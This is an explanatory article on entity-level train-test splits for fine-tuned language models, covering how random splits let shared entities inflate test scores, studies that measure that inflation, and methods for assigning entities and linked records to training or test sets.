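# Entity-level train-test splits for fine-tuned language models: what they rule out and what they leave open

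## What an entity-level split is and why it is used

An entity-level split divides a dataset into training data and test data so that no person, place, company or other named thing appears in both. Researchers who fine-tune language models use such splits to check whether a model has learned something general or has only stored facts about the names in its training data. The practice grew out of work in the 2010s on relations between words, where researchers found that simple classifiers scored well for the wrong reason.

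A language model goes through training in stages. Pretraining comes first: the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of general text, and along the way the model picks up a great many facts about the world. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as answering medical questions. The model as it stood before the fine-tuning under study is the base model. (It need not be fresh from pretraining. Plenty of studies start from a model that a company has already tuned to follow instructions.)

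A fine-tuning dataset consists of records, each of which is one example, such as a question with its answer. A record may mention several entities, which are particular named things such as Alan Turing or Princeton University. The researcher sets some records aside as a test set, fine-tunes the model on the rest, and uses the test score to estimate how well the model will answer new questions.

That estimate is only good if the test records are new to the model. For decades, researchers usually required only that training and test data differ, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers. They normally met this requirement with a random split, which assigns records to training or test by chance and ignores the entities in them. Scores on random splits rose to human level on many tasks, but a series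 of studies then found that models with those scores failed on slightly different data, in some cases because they had relied on memorisation.

### How a random split gives answers away

Suppose a model is fine-tuned to answer questions about people, using a dataset with several records on each person. Two of the records on Turing are "Where did Alan Turing take his doctorate?" and "Which university gave Alan Turing his PhD?", both with the answer "Princeton". A random split may well put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can then answer the test question correctly just by having memorized that Turing goes with Princeton, even if it has learned nothing about answering questions about anyone else.

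This is fine-tuning memorisation, in which the model answers a test record using what it stored about that record's entity during fine-tuning. It is possible here because of contamination, a broader term for the presence of test records, or information that gives away their answers, in any training data.

A little arithmetic shows how common such overlaps are. Suppose the dataset has $k$ records on each person, and each record goes to training with probability $p$, independently of the others. A test record then has at least one companion in the training data, a record about the same person, with probability

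$$1-(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If a random split puts 80% of the records in training and each person has five records, about 99.8% of test records concern someone who also appears in the training data. With two records per person, the figure is still 80%. These other records don't always contain the answer. A training record about Turing's profession doesn't include the word "Princeton", for example, but it may still help the model narrow its guess.

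An entity-level split ensures that no entity appears in both the training and test sets. Write $E(r)$ for the set of entities that a record $r$ mentions. For every training record $r$ and test record $r'$, a random split requires only that $r \neq r'$, while an entity-level split requires that $E(r) \cap E(r') = \varnothing$. All records that mention Alan Turing, for example, must go to the same side. If that is the test side, Turing is a held-out entity, one that appears in the test set and nowhere in the fine-tuning data. "Turing", "A. M. Turing" and "Alan Mathison Turing" are surface forms of one entity, meaning different ways of writing its name, and a split that treats them as three people leaks in much the same way as a random split.

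### Three things a good score might reflect

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers nine in ten test questions correctly. It may have memorized the facts during fine-tuning, as in the Turing and Princeton example above. It may also have learned them during pretraining. A long Wikipedia article and many books cover Turing's life, so the base model's training data very likely included his doctorate. This earlier contact with an entity, or with facts about it, is called pretraining exposure. Finally, the model may have learned a rule that works for entities absent from its training data, which is usually what people hope for.

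Such a rule needs information to work from. If a question about where a stranger took a doctorate comes with no further information, there is hardly any room for a rule, since nobody can work out the answer from first principles. If the record includes a short text about the person, the rule can be a way of finding the answer in that text. Or the model might already know the separate facts and have to combine them. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes an artificial world of this second kind, in which pairs of simple facts chain together into composite ones, and the same chaining rules hold across groups of entities that have no members in common. In the running example, "Turing took his doctorate at Princeton" and "Princeton is in New Jersey" together give the state in which Turing took his doctorate. The same step works for any graduate of any American university.

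An experiment in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) illustrates the intended inference. The researchers trained a model on every simple fact about every entity and on composite questions about some of the entities, then tested it on composite questions about the others. No training record contained the answers to the test questions, so if the model gets them right, it has presumably carried over a way of combining facts. Strictly, this is not an entity-level split, because the test entities appear in the simple facts used for training, and the researchers held out only the composite questions about them.

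When the entities are real people and the split is done properly, the fine-tuning data doesn't mention anyone in the test set. If the model still answers questions about them correctly, the argument goes, what it learned in fine-tuning is not tied to particular people. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) applies much the same reasoning to verbs. The study fine-tunes models on inferences that depend on grammatical constructions, and keeps every verb in a construction's test set out of that construction's training data. The stated purpose is to credit any improvement to a grasp of the construction "rather than memorisation of specific lexical fillers".

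An entity-level split prevents the model from learning facts about the test entities during fine-tuning, but the model may have already learned them during pretraining. Even if Turing appears in no fine-tuning record, the model may still know about his time at Princeton. In that case, we can't use a correct answer to judge what fine-tuning taught.

Some researchers deliberately use held-out questions to measure what a model knew before fine-tuning. The main experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tunes models on short questions drawn from Wikipedia, mixing facts that the base model knew with facts that it didn't. The held-out set consists entirely of facts that the base model already knew well, so a good score means that the model has kept its knowledge through fine-tuning. A test set of held-out famous people, meant to measure generalisation,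 could easily measure the same thing by accident. Even when the base model gets an answer wrong, it may have learned something about that answer in pretraining. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model began to answer correctly during fine-tuning for 5.8% of the held-out biological terms that it had first got wrong, and traces of the answer in the base model strongly predicted which ones.

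In their classification of experiments, Hupkes and colleagues distinguish differences between fine-tuning and test data from differences between pretraining and test data. An entity-level split creates only the first kind. The second is hard even to check, because pretraining collections are huge and often closed to the public. The surest way to get an entity that is absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning data is to invent one. The invented entity's name and facts cannot have appeared in the model's training data, so a correct answer about it has to come from the material in the question, a rule, or a lucky guess.

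### From shared words to shared entities

The problem with random splits showed up clearly in work on hypernymy, the "is a kind of" relation between *dog* and *animal*. In the early 2010s researchers began to represent each word by a vector, a list of numbers that summarises which other words occur near it in a large body of text, and to train classifiers on pairs of vectors. *Inclusive yet Selective* (Roller, Erk and Boleda, 2014) tested two such classifiers on about 14,000 pairs of nouns. They had to decide whether the second noun was a broader category for the first, a sibling in the same category, a part of it, or unrelated. One classifier, Concat, received the two vectors side by side, while the other, Diff, used the differences between them.

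When the same words could appear in both training and test data, though in different pairs, Concat had an accuracy of 0.98 and Diff 0.90. Roller and colleagues then held out one noun at a time and removed from the training data every pair that shared a word with the test pairs. Accuracy fell to 0.76 for Concat and 0.84 for Diff.

The reversal is more interesting than the drop because anyone choosing between the two methods on the looser test would have chosen Concat, which Roller and colleagues judged to be memorising instead of learning the relation. Concat might do this because it receives the whole vector for *animal* and can learn that pairs with this vector in second place are usually positive, whatever comes first. Diff receives only the difference between the two words' vectors, which makes this harder to learn.

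Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014) raised the same concern in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*. A classifier trained on many pairs like *cat–animal* and *dog–animal* will guess that a rabbit is an animal, and that an animal is not a rabbit, so it will beat chance without using any information about rabbits. This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the dataset without the ability the test is meant to measure. Weeds and colleagues concluded that a valid test set must not let a classifier score better by learning which words sit near the top of the hierarchy. As one check, they replaced the real word vectors with random ones, which contain no information about meaning. A classifier that still does well must be getting its answers from the training pairs.

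In 2015 Omer Levy, Steffen Remus and colleagues named the problem "lexical memorization" in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* They argued that classifiers mostly learned whether a single word was a typical category name, and they proposed a "lexical split", with separate vocabularies for training and test. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) adopted the split in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* and also gave the validation set, the records used to tune a model's settings, its own vocabulary. They had noticed that when the validation set shared words with the training data, tuning favoured the settings that best helped the model memorise.

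Shwartz and colleagues also had doubts about the lexical split. They argued that in ordinary use, a system has usually encountered at least one of the two words before, and knowing that *animal* is often a category name is then useful. They also found that their own system did worse on the lexical split for a reason other than memorisation. When trained on that split, it relied on very general patterns such as "X is Y", which also fit sentences like "chocolate is a big problem". A lower score on the stricter split therefore does not necessarily measure how much a model had memorised on the looser one.

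Researchers soon extended the idea from words to named entities. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) trained a model to answer questions such as "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?" from a sentence about the person, or to report that the sentence held no answer. They divided the data by the entity in the question, so that Turing appeared only in training and Jobs only in the test. On new entities, the best versions of the model scored about 90 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. A separate split held out whole relations, so that a model might face questions about education without having trained on any, and the best score was 41. Both tests used the same kind of model and the same source of data, so whether the model "generalises" depends heavily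 on what the experimenters held out. The good result on new entities is also easier to interpret than most, because any answer is in the sentence and the model doesn't need to know who Jobs was.

Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, applied the word-pair method to entities, using pairs such as *Einstein–scientist*. They removed from the training data every pair that shared an entity or a category with a test pair. Without this filter, F1 was 0.02 to 0.18 higher, depending on the kind of wrong pair the classifier had to reject.

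In the word-pair studies, the held-out words were new only to the classifier. Roller and colleagues built their main vectors from 2.8 billion words of text and kept only words that occurred at least 500 times, so the vectors already reflected many uses of every test word. This suited their purpose, which was to find out whether the vectors contained the relation. A fine-tuned language model does not separate word statistics from the classifier so cleanly. Fine-tuning trains the same network that was pretrained, and the pretraining text may have stated the answer explicitly.

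The old complaint still appears in current work. In *RADAR*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a LLaMA model to fill in missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and the relations between them. They object that ordinary fine-tuning encourages a model to exploit which entity names tend to occur with which relations, and they ask whether their own method carries over to "unseen entities". "Unseen" here has to mean unseen in fine-tuning, because LLaMA's pretraining data may have included those entities.

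## How much shared entities inflate test scores

When a dataset has several records per entity, a random split produces a test set that mixes familiar entities, which also appear in the fine-tuning data, with new ones. Let $s$ be the share of test records about familiar entities, and let the model's accuracy be $A_{\text{seen}}$ on those and $A_{\text{new}}$ on the rest. Its overall score is then

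$$A = s\,A_{\text{seen}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{new}},$$

which is higher than its accuracy on new entities by $s\,(A_{\text{seen}}-A_{\text{new}})$. So the inflation is large only if familiar entities are common in the test set and the model does much better on them. In several well-known datasets both conditions hold. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because familiar entities tend to be famous ones, and questions about them may be easier for any model, whatever its training data.

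### Repeated questions and repeated answers

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three collections of factual questions. Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from search engines, and TriviaQA comes from trivia websites. All three had random splits, and no question appeared word for word in both the training and test sets.

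A simple automatic search showed that 58% to 72% of test questions shared an answer with a training question. Finding reworded questions required human readers, who compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with training questions that had similar answers. They found that 28% to 34% had a paraphrase in the training data with the same answer. Most of these pairs were nearly identical, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" in the test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" in the training set.

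Lewis and colleagues then scored several models separately on questions repeated from the training data, new questions whose answers appeared there, and questions whose answers did not. The fine-tuned language models BART and T5-11B had to answer from memory, while Fusion-in-Decoder could consult 100 Wikipedia documents for each question. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers on Natural Questions.

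| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Together with the size of each group, these scores suggest that repeated questions accounted for roughly 86% of BART's right answers and 71% of T5-11B's, but less than half of Fusion-in-Decoder's.

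The nearest-neighbour system in the last row finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns its answer. It scores zero on questions whose answers are missing from the training data because it cannot produce those answers. Its overall score still matched BART's on Natural Questions, was higher on TriviaQA (28.9 to 26.7) and was slightly lower on WebQuestions (26.4 to 27.4). A cruder version, which compares questions by the words they share and needs no training, reached 22.2 on Natural Questions. The breakdown by overlap already suggests that BART relied on fine-tuning memorisation, and the baselines show that lookup alone can score about as well as BART on these tests. BART's overall score of 26.5 on Natural Questions is therefore not evidence, on its own, that it could do more than look up answers.

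I don't think the whole drop from 67.6 to 0.8 is memorisation, however.

Lewis and colleagues point out that the questions with no overlap have fewer common answers, such as countries and public figures. These questions are therefore probably harder for any system. The sorting is also based on overlap in questions and answers rather than entities, so a question with no overlap may concern a new entity or just a new combination of familiar ones.

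### Varying the overlap on purpose

Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, controlled the amount of overlap by keeping the test set fixed and varying the training data, whereas sorting a finished test set leaves the overlap unchanged. They studied named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names in a text and labels each one as a person, a place and so on. They counted a training record as contaminated if it contained at least one entity from the test set, and built training sets with 0% to 100% of records contaminated, in steps of 10%. Within each dataset, every training set had the same number of records. With five training sets at each of the eleven levels, five datasets and three kinds of model, they trained 825 models in total.

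Of the two shares behind F1, precision is here the share of marked names that are right, and recall is the share of the names in the text that the model finds. To estimate F1 on new entities, Babl and colleagues kept the precision for all names but computed recall only on names absent from the training data:

$$F_1^{\text{clean}} = \frac{2\,P_{\text{all}}\,R_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{all}}+R_{\text{new}}}.$$

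They mixed the two because precision on new names alone is awkward to compute. In their example, Alice and Bob meet at Checkpoint Charlie. Alice appears in the training data, and the model marks Alice, Bob and (wrongly) Charlie as people. If only new names counted as right, correctly marking Alice would count as an error. Deleting Alice from the model's output first avoids this and leaves one right name out of two. Babl and colleagues instead used the precision for all names, which is simpler and here is two out of three. This tends to make the clean F1 too high, so the gap between ordinary and clean F1 is, if anything, an underestimate.

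That gap grew with contamination, with a correlation of 0.57 across all the models. Contamination correlated at 0.52 with F1 on familiar names but only 0.18 with F1 on new ones, so the extra overlap mostly helped with names in the training data. However, contaminated records also tend to contain more names, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

Babl and colleagues also trained the models on the original, full training sets. Their abstract puts the gaps at 2% to 10%, but the individual results run from 1.6 points to 14.9. The largest were on a dataset of *New York Times* articles with a contamination rate of 99%. There the three models had ordinary F1 scores between 94.4 and 95.0, and anyone would have called them equally good. Their clean F1 scores were 87.4, 82.1 and 79.5. (The paper also offers a minimum-cut method for making splits with little or no overlap.)

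### Recited facts and random labels

In *Split and Rephrase*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2018) read their models' output and found what the models were doing instead of the task, which a gap in scores doesn't reveal. They had trained neural networks to break a long sentence into several short ones with the same content. The networks scored up to 77.5 on BLEU, which measures how closely the output's wording matches reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The best earlier system that used only the text had scored 48.9.

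The model's short sentences often contained facts missing from the input. Of the 1,693 sentences it produced, 1,645 appeared word for word in the training data. When Aharoni and Goldberg entered only the name "Alan Shepard", repeated three times, the model output that Alan Shepard was dead and had been a test pilot. It had learned to recognize an entity and output facts about it. This earned a high score because about 90% of the distinct short sentences in the test set were also in the training set.

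They then made a new split in which each fact appeared on one side only. BLEU for the same kind of network fell to between 5 and 7, while returning the input unchanged would have scored about 56. 25 of the 120 test entities still appeared in training, so this wasn't an entity-level split. The fall also wasn't all due to memorisation, because the networks could only write words from their training vocabulary, which covered 96% of the test vocabulary on the old split and 62% on the new one. A version that could copy words from the input scored 25 BLEU. Current language models assemble words from smaller pieces, so an unfamiliar name is much less of an obstacle to them.

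Overlap can produce a high score even when the labels are random. In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) tested whether the word vectors of systems that translate from French contained grammatical information by training classifiers on the vectors to predict properties such as gender. As a check, they gave a random half of the vocabulary a meaningless label and trained classifiers to predict that. With the same words in training and test, a linear classifier was right 86% of the time and a non-linear one 98%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Each word always had the same vector, so a classifier could learn the labels one word at a time.

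Bisazza and Tump therefore gave the training and test sets separate vocabularies. On new words, the classifiers predicted real grammatical properties from these vectors no better than if they had always guessed the most common value. Without the split, Bisazza and Tump might well have reported that the vectors encoded grammar.

Words shared between training and test data can inflate scores even when a word's vector changes with the surrounding sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used such vectors from ELMo, an early pretrained language model, and assigned every English word a random part of speech from a list of 45. A small neural network predicted these random labels with 92.8% accuracy, against 97.3% for the real parts of speech. A linear classifier scored 97.2% on the real labels but only 71.2% on the random ones, so its score on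 the real labels is better evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech.

Tests with random labels measure how much a classifier can memorise, but it may memorise less when the labels follow a real pattern. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the best strategy on random labels is to memorise the training words' labels and guess the most common label for new words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) therefore keeps the real labels. The study randomly divides the training sentences into two halves, trains a classifier on one half, and compares its accuracy on words found only in that half with its accuracy on words found only in the other. Because the split is random, the two groups of words should otherwise be equally difficult.

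A gap remains even with this design, which removes the main doubt about the comparisons in Lewis and colleagues' study. The gap ranged from 4 to 24 points for fixed vectors, which are the same in every sentence, and stayed below 5 points for vectors that depend on context. It generally shrank as the training data grew. With a linear classifier on fixed vectors, it fell from 24 points with 50 training sentences to 5 with 30,000.

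### Measurements on large fine-tuned models

BART and T5 are older models, and Babl and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to large language models. Few newer measurements isolate the effect of shared entities in fine-tuning. Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026) made the most direct one in *Padārtha*, which tested name recognition on the *Mahābhārata*, the Sanskrit epic. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-12B, and also tested both without fine-tuning, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of names each model found and correctly labelled with one of five broad categories.

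| Model | Names seen in training data | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, examples in prompt | 30.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B, examples in prompt | 59.3 | 26.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, examples in prompt | 86.3 | 67.2 |

Fine-tuning raised Gemma's recall by almost 18 points on names in the training data and by less than one point on new names. Qwen's recall rose by 51 points on names in the training data and by 7 on new ones. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted models worked in two steps and used a different output format, but format alone seems unlikely to explain why the gains were so much larger on familiar names.

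Part of the gap comes from the new names being harder, not from fine-tuning. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not fine-tuned, also scored 19 points lower on them. Sarkar and colleagues deliberately chose test verses with rare names. They also counted a name as seen only if its exact spelling occurred in training, so some "new" names probably refer to entities that appeared in training under a different form.

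*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that large language models don't rely on memorised labels to recognise names, because eight models did far worse with five examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning. This is evidence against reliance on labels memorised during pretraining. The fine-tuned models could still have memorised labels from the fine-tuning data, as Qwen and Gemma seem to have done.

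Overlap also matters for small classifiers trained on the internal activations of large models. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of detecting when a model has answered a question about a scientist wrongly. One detector was a small neural network that reads the activations. The other removed influential words from the question and tracked how the model's preference changed. They measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

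With Llama as the model under study, the two detectors scored almost equally well on a random split, at 0.904 and 0.917. When all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split, the activation-reading detector fell to 0.765, while the other barely changed, at 0.908. (The 0.765 is from the paper's table, but its text gives 0.730.) The random-split scores came from single test sets and the others from five-fold cross-validation, which might explain a little of the difference. Still, Roller and colleagues found much the same pattern with word pairs in 2014, where the looser test hid one method's weakness.

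*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a result similar to the random-label one. Classifiers trained on the activations of fine-tuned models scored close to a perfect 1.0, even in a control with nothing meaningful to find, because identical or nearly identical activations appeared in both the training and test data. Keeping duplicates on the same side of the split removed the leak. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, avoids the problem by using different words for training and test.

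Other recent studies found much smaller effects, though they mostly looked at repeated records or text, not shared entities:

- In *Our Own Jev* (2026), 56 of 200 held-out sessions overlapped with the training data. Without them, the accuracy of the fine-tuned models fell by only 1.5 to 3.8 points. A model with no such training scored 83.9% on the overlapping sessions and 68.1% on the rest, so the overlapping ones were simply easier.
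- In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), overlap affected between 0.6% and 53.2% of test cases, depending on the scientific domain. Removing those cases did not change the ranking of the seven models.
- *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) compares the extra gains of 27 fine-tuned models on different benchmarks. The average was 6.9 points on benchmarks that shared a lot of text with a public training corpus and 5.0 on the others.

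*FlexiSLM* (2026), a paper on a spoken language model, likewise reports that most systems scored lower after overlapping questions were removed, and suggests that these were common questions that are easy for models. A difference in scores between familiar and new records is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the difference is smaller for a model without the fine-tuning.

The large effects all involve facts that stay the same from record to record, such as a scientist's name, a character's category or the answer to a trivia question, so a model can store and reuse them. Storing facts about the entity helps less when the answer depends on the text in the record. That would fit the result of Levy, Seo and colleagues, whose model did well on new entities when it could read the answer in the sentence.

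### Familiar entities in real use

A reasonable objection to treating all this as inflation, which Shwartz and colleagues raised about word pairs, is that many of the entities will be familiar in ordinary use. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* adds that words absent from the training data are mostly rare, so a test of only those words doesn't represent the language. On this view, an entity-level split underestimates performance, and a random split gives the right estimate.

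Whether that is correct depends on $s$, the share of familiar entities. In Sarkar and colleagues' test set, about half of the name mentions were new, and the fine-tuned Qwen found 53% of all names. If its recall on each group stayed the same, it would find 76% of names in a text where 90% were familiar, and 31% where 10% were. Each figure is a correct estimate for texts with that mix of familiar and new names, so a random split gives the right estimate only if the mix in the dataset matches the mix in use.

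A fine-tuned model is sometimes used on the same entities it was trained on. A shop that fine-tunes a model on questions about its 500 products, and expects questions about the same products, should test on those products. Search engine users often repeat the same questions, so even the repeated questions in Natural Questions may be a fair sample of what a search engine has to handle. For a model that reads the news, a test on entities from the training data is likely to become less representative as new people and companies appear.

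The objection also applies only to estimates of performance in use, not to claims about what a model learned. A score that a lookup table can match doesn't show that fine-tuning taught a model to answer questions or recognise names. Even for practical purposes, the overall score can hide differences between models that matter later. The three name recognisers on the *New York Times* data are interchangeable as long as nearly every name is familiar, but they differ by up to 13 points in the share of new names they find.

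## How to build the split

When a random split puts 80% of records in training, nearly every test record about an entity with five records has a companion in the training data, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Records that mention several entities fare even worse. If entity $e$ has $k_e$ records, and the entities in a record don't occur together anywhere else, the record is free of overlap only when all of their other records land in the test set too. The probability of that is

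$$0.2^{\sum_e (k_e-1)}.$$

For two entities with five records each, this is about 1 in 390,000.

Splitting at random and then dropping every test record that shares an entity with the training data removes the overlap, but it skews the test set heavily toward obscure entities, which have few records. Suppose half of the entities have one record each and the other half have five. The five-record entities account for five-sixths of all records, but less than 1% of the test records left after filtering.

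It is better to assign entities to training or test before assigning records. The researcher chooses which kind of entity to separate, maps all the surface forms of each entity to one identifier, splits the entities, assigns the records accordingly, and audits the result. Most problems come from names and from records that mention more than one entity.

### Choosing which entities to separate

Under the strictest standard, training and test records share no entity of any kind, but few real datasets can meet it. For example, a question about Turing's doctorate involves both Turing and Princeton, so separating universities as well as people would put everyone who studied at Princeton on the same side of the split. It is usually more sensible to separate only the kind of entity that the claim is about. A test of whether a model can answer questions about new people should separate people and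 let universities appear on both sides, although the model can still learn which universities are common answers.

*IRC-Bench* (Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin, 2026) is an example of this kind of choice. Its dataset consists of short first-person passages based on oral-history interviews. A language model replaced the name of one person, place, event or other entity in each passage with a description, such as "the attack on the naval base in Hawaii", and the task is to name that entity. All passages with the same missing entity are on the same side of the split, but other names and speakers can appear on both sides. The 25,136 passages come from about 1,600 interviews, so most speakers almost certainly do. This overlap is acceptable for a claim about recognising new entities, but the same split couldn't support a claim about understanding new speakers.

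Sometimes the right unit is larger than a single entity. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model decides whether two US government suppliers belong to the same corporate family. A model could memorise a family from some of its members and recognise the others, so Gupta kept each family on one side of the split. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), a study of word pairs, the unit is the dictionary form of a word, so "body" and "bodies" count as one.

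The natural unit may also be unknown. Criminals build many phishing websites from the same ready-made kits, but datasets of these sites rarely include the kit's name. *PhreshPhish* (2025) therefore drops test pages that are too similar to any training page. It finds them with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar items so that the computer doesn't have to compare every pair. This removes near-copies, but a test page could still come from the same kit as a training page if the two look different enough.

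### Giving each entity one identifier

Software that compares strings will treat "Turing" and "A. M. Turing" as two people. Aperstein and colleagues had a language model propose a Wikipedia title for every name it found, then looked up each title in Wikidata. Wikidata is a free database that gives every entity its own identifier and often lists its aliases. All 12,337 entities in the final dataset have an identifier, but only 51.2% have a listed alias, so a check that relies on those lists will miss many nicknames and abbreviations.

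Wikipedia's redirects are another source of names. A reader who looks up "NYT", for example, arrives at the article on *The New York Times*. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used redirects to build RedirectQA, a dataset that asks for the same fact about an entity under different names. They selected 33 suitable categories of redirect by hand, because some redirects connect different entities, such as a book and its author.

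In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs of questions, each pair asking about one entity under two names, the older open model Pythia-12B answered only one of the two questions correctly in 23.7% of pairs. This was usually the question that used the title of the entity's Wikipedia article. When the model answered that question correctly, it got the one with the alternative name wrong about 40% of the time. For example, it identified David Guetta as a DJ but "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms, as an actor.

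The main experiment covered 13 models. Their answers were most consistent across spelling variants, such as a missing accent or full stop, and least consistent across aliases and abbreviations, with common errors generally in between. Initialisms like "NYT" were especially hard. Alternative long names were easier, possibly because they contain more clues to the entity.

Sloppy matching may let training records about Jack Back help a model with test records about David Guetta, even if the model appears not to connect the two names. Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name occurred in the pretraining text of some of the models. An entity's total frequency under all its names predicted accuracy even after they controlled for the frequency of the name in the question. For Pythia-12B and article titles, the partial correlation was 0.148 for the entity's total frequency and −0.009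 for the title's own frequency.

These correlations are small, but they suggest that facts learned under one name partly carry over to others. The evidence concerns pretraining, and facts from a much smaller fine-tuning dataset may carry over less well. Still, putting two names of one entity on different sides of the split is safe only if nothing carries over. Asking the model whether it connects the names is not a reliable check. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names meant the same thing, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

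Some companies are related even though their names give no sign of it. For example, HEICO Corp owns Blue Aerospace LLC. In Gupta's benchmark, 23.5% of the true parent–subsidiary pairs have no distinctive word in common, and the best of five matching methods found only 4.2% of such pairs in the test set. Gupta had to take the families from a government registry, and even that was not fully reliable. Two versions of the registry both listed a parent for 248 companies, but the parents differed substantially in 18.5% of these cases.

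If matching misses a link, the same entity can end up on both sides of the split unnoticed. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) gives missing metadata as one cause, since it can make related recordings look unrelated. A false link usually does less damage. Gupta and colleagues' *Instantiation* dataset includes two people called William Gilbert, a poet and a physicist, and treating them as one person would only force them onto the same side. Merging doubtful cases is therefore safer, unless false links begin to chain together. Gupta's corporate benchmark merges any two families that share a company or a normalised name.

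### Keeping linked records together

If every record counts towards only one entity, the researcher can simply shuffle the list of entities, divide it at the chosen ratio, and put each record in the same set as its entity. Aperstein and colleagues assigned 70% of their entities to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing. The shares of records were 71.5%, 10.1% and 18.4%, close to the target because the average entity has only about two passages. If a few entities are very common, the shares of records could be far from the target.

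When records mention several entities, it helps to draw the dataset as a graph. Each record is a point, and a line joins two records if they have an entity in common. A connected component is a group of records that one can reach from each other by following the lines. Take four records that mention the following:

- A: Turing and Princeton
- B: Turing and Cambridge
- C: Einstein and Princeton
- D: Einstein and Zurich

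B and D share no entity, but all four records belong to one component because B shares Turing with A, A shares Princeton with C, and C shares Einstein with D. Records in different components can't share an entity, so assigning each component entirely to training or test guarantees that no entity appears in both, provided the identifiers are right.

Components differ in size, so dividing them 80/20 doesn't divide the records 80/20. Gupta therefore assigns the largest components first, each to whichever part of the split is furthest below its target. The many small components then fill the remaining gaps. The 13,716 true pairs ended up in groups of 8,229, 2,744 and 2,743, almost exactly the intended 60/20/20.

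### When one component takes over

If 30% of records mention the United States, at least 30% of the dataset is in one component. The other entities in those records link them to further records, which join the same component. As links accumulate, a dataset can suddenly merge into a single component. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that in a large graph with randomly placed links, a component containing a sizeable share of the points appears once the average point has more than one link. Links in real datasets are not random, but the same kind of jump occurs.

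Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured the percentage of passages in the largest component for six collections of instructions and similar documents. They first linked passages with the same or nearly the same wording, then passages from the same document, and finally used both kinds of link at once. The table shows the results.

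| Collection | Similar wording | Same document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 41.6 |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 10.6 |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Doc2Dial would have been easy to split with either kind of link alone, but using both makes an easy split impossible. This is presumably because stock sentences connect many documents, although Zheng and Xu couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that the merged graphs just have more links. They knew about MyFixit's collapse beforehand, so the table is weak evidence of how common such collapses are. The same problem can arise in a dataset about people when the researcher links records by university as well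 as by person.

It is worth measuring the components before attempting a split. Zheng and Xu report the largest component's share and an effective number of components,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of passages in component $j$. Ten components of equal size give $N_{\text{eff}}=10$. Doc2Dial still has 18 components with both kinds of link, but its $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.024, so for practical purposes it has one. Zheng and Xu's criteria ask for at least 30. They also cap the largest component at 20% of the dataset, the size of the smallest part in their planned split, since a component can't fit into a part smaller than itself.

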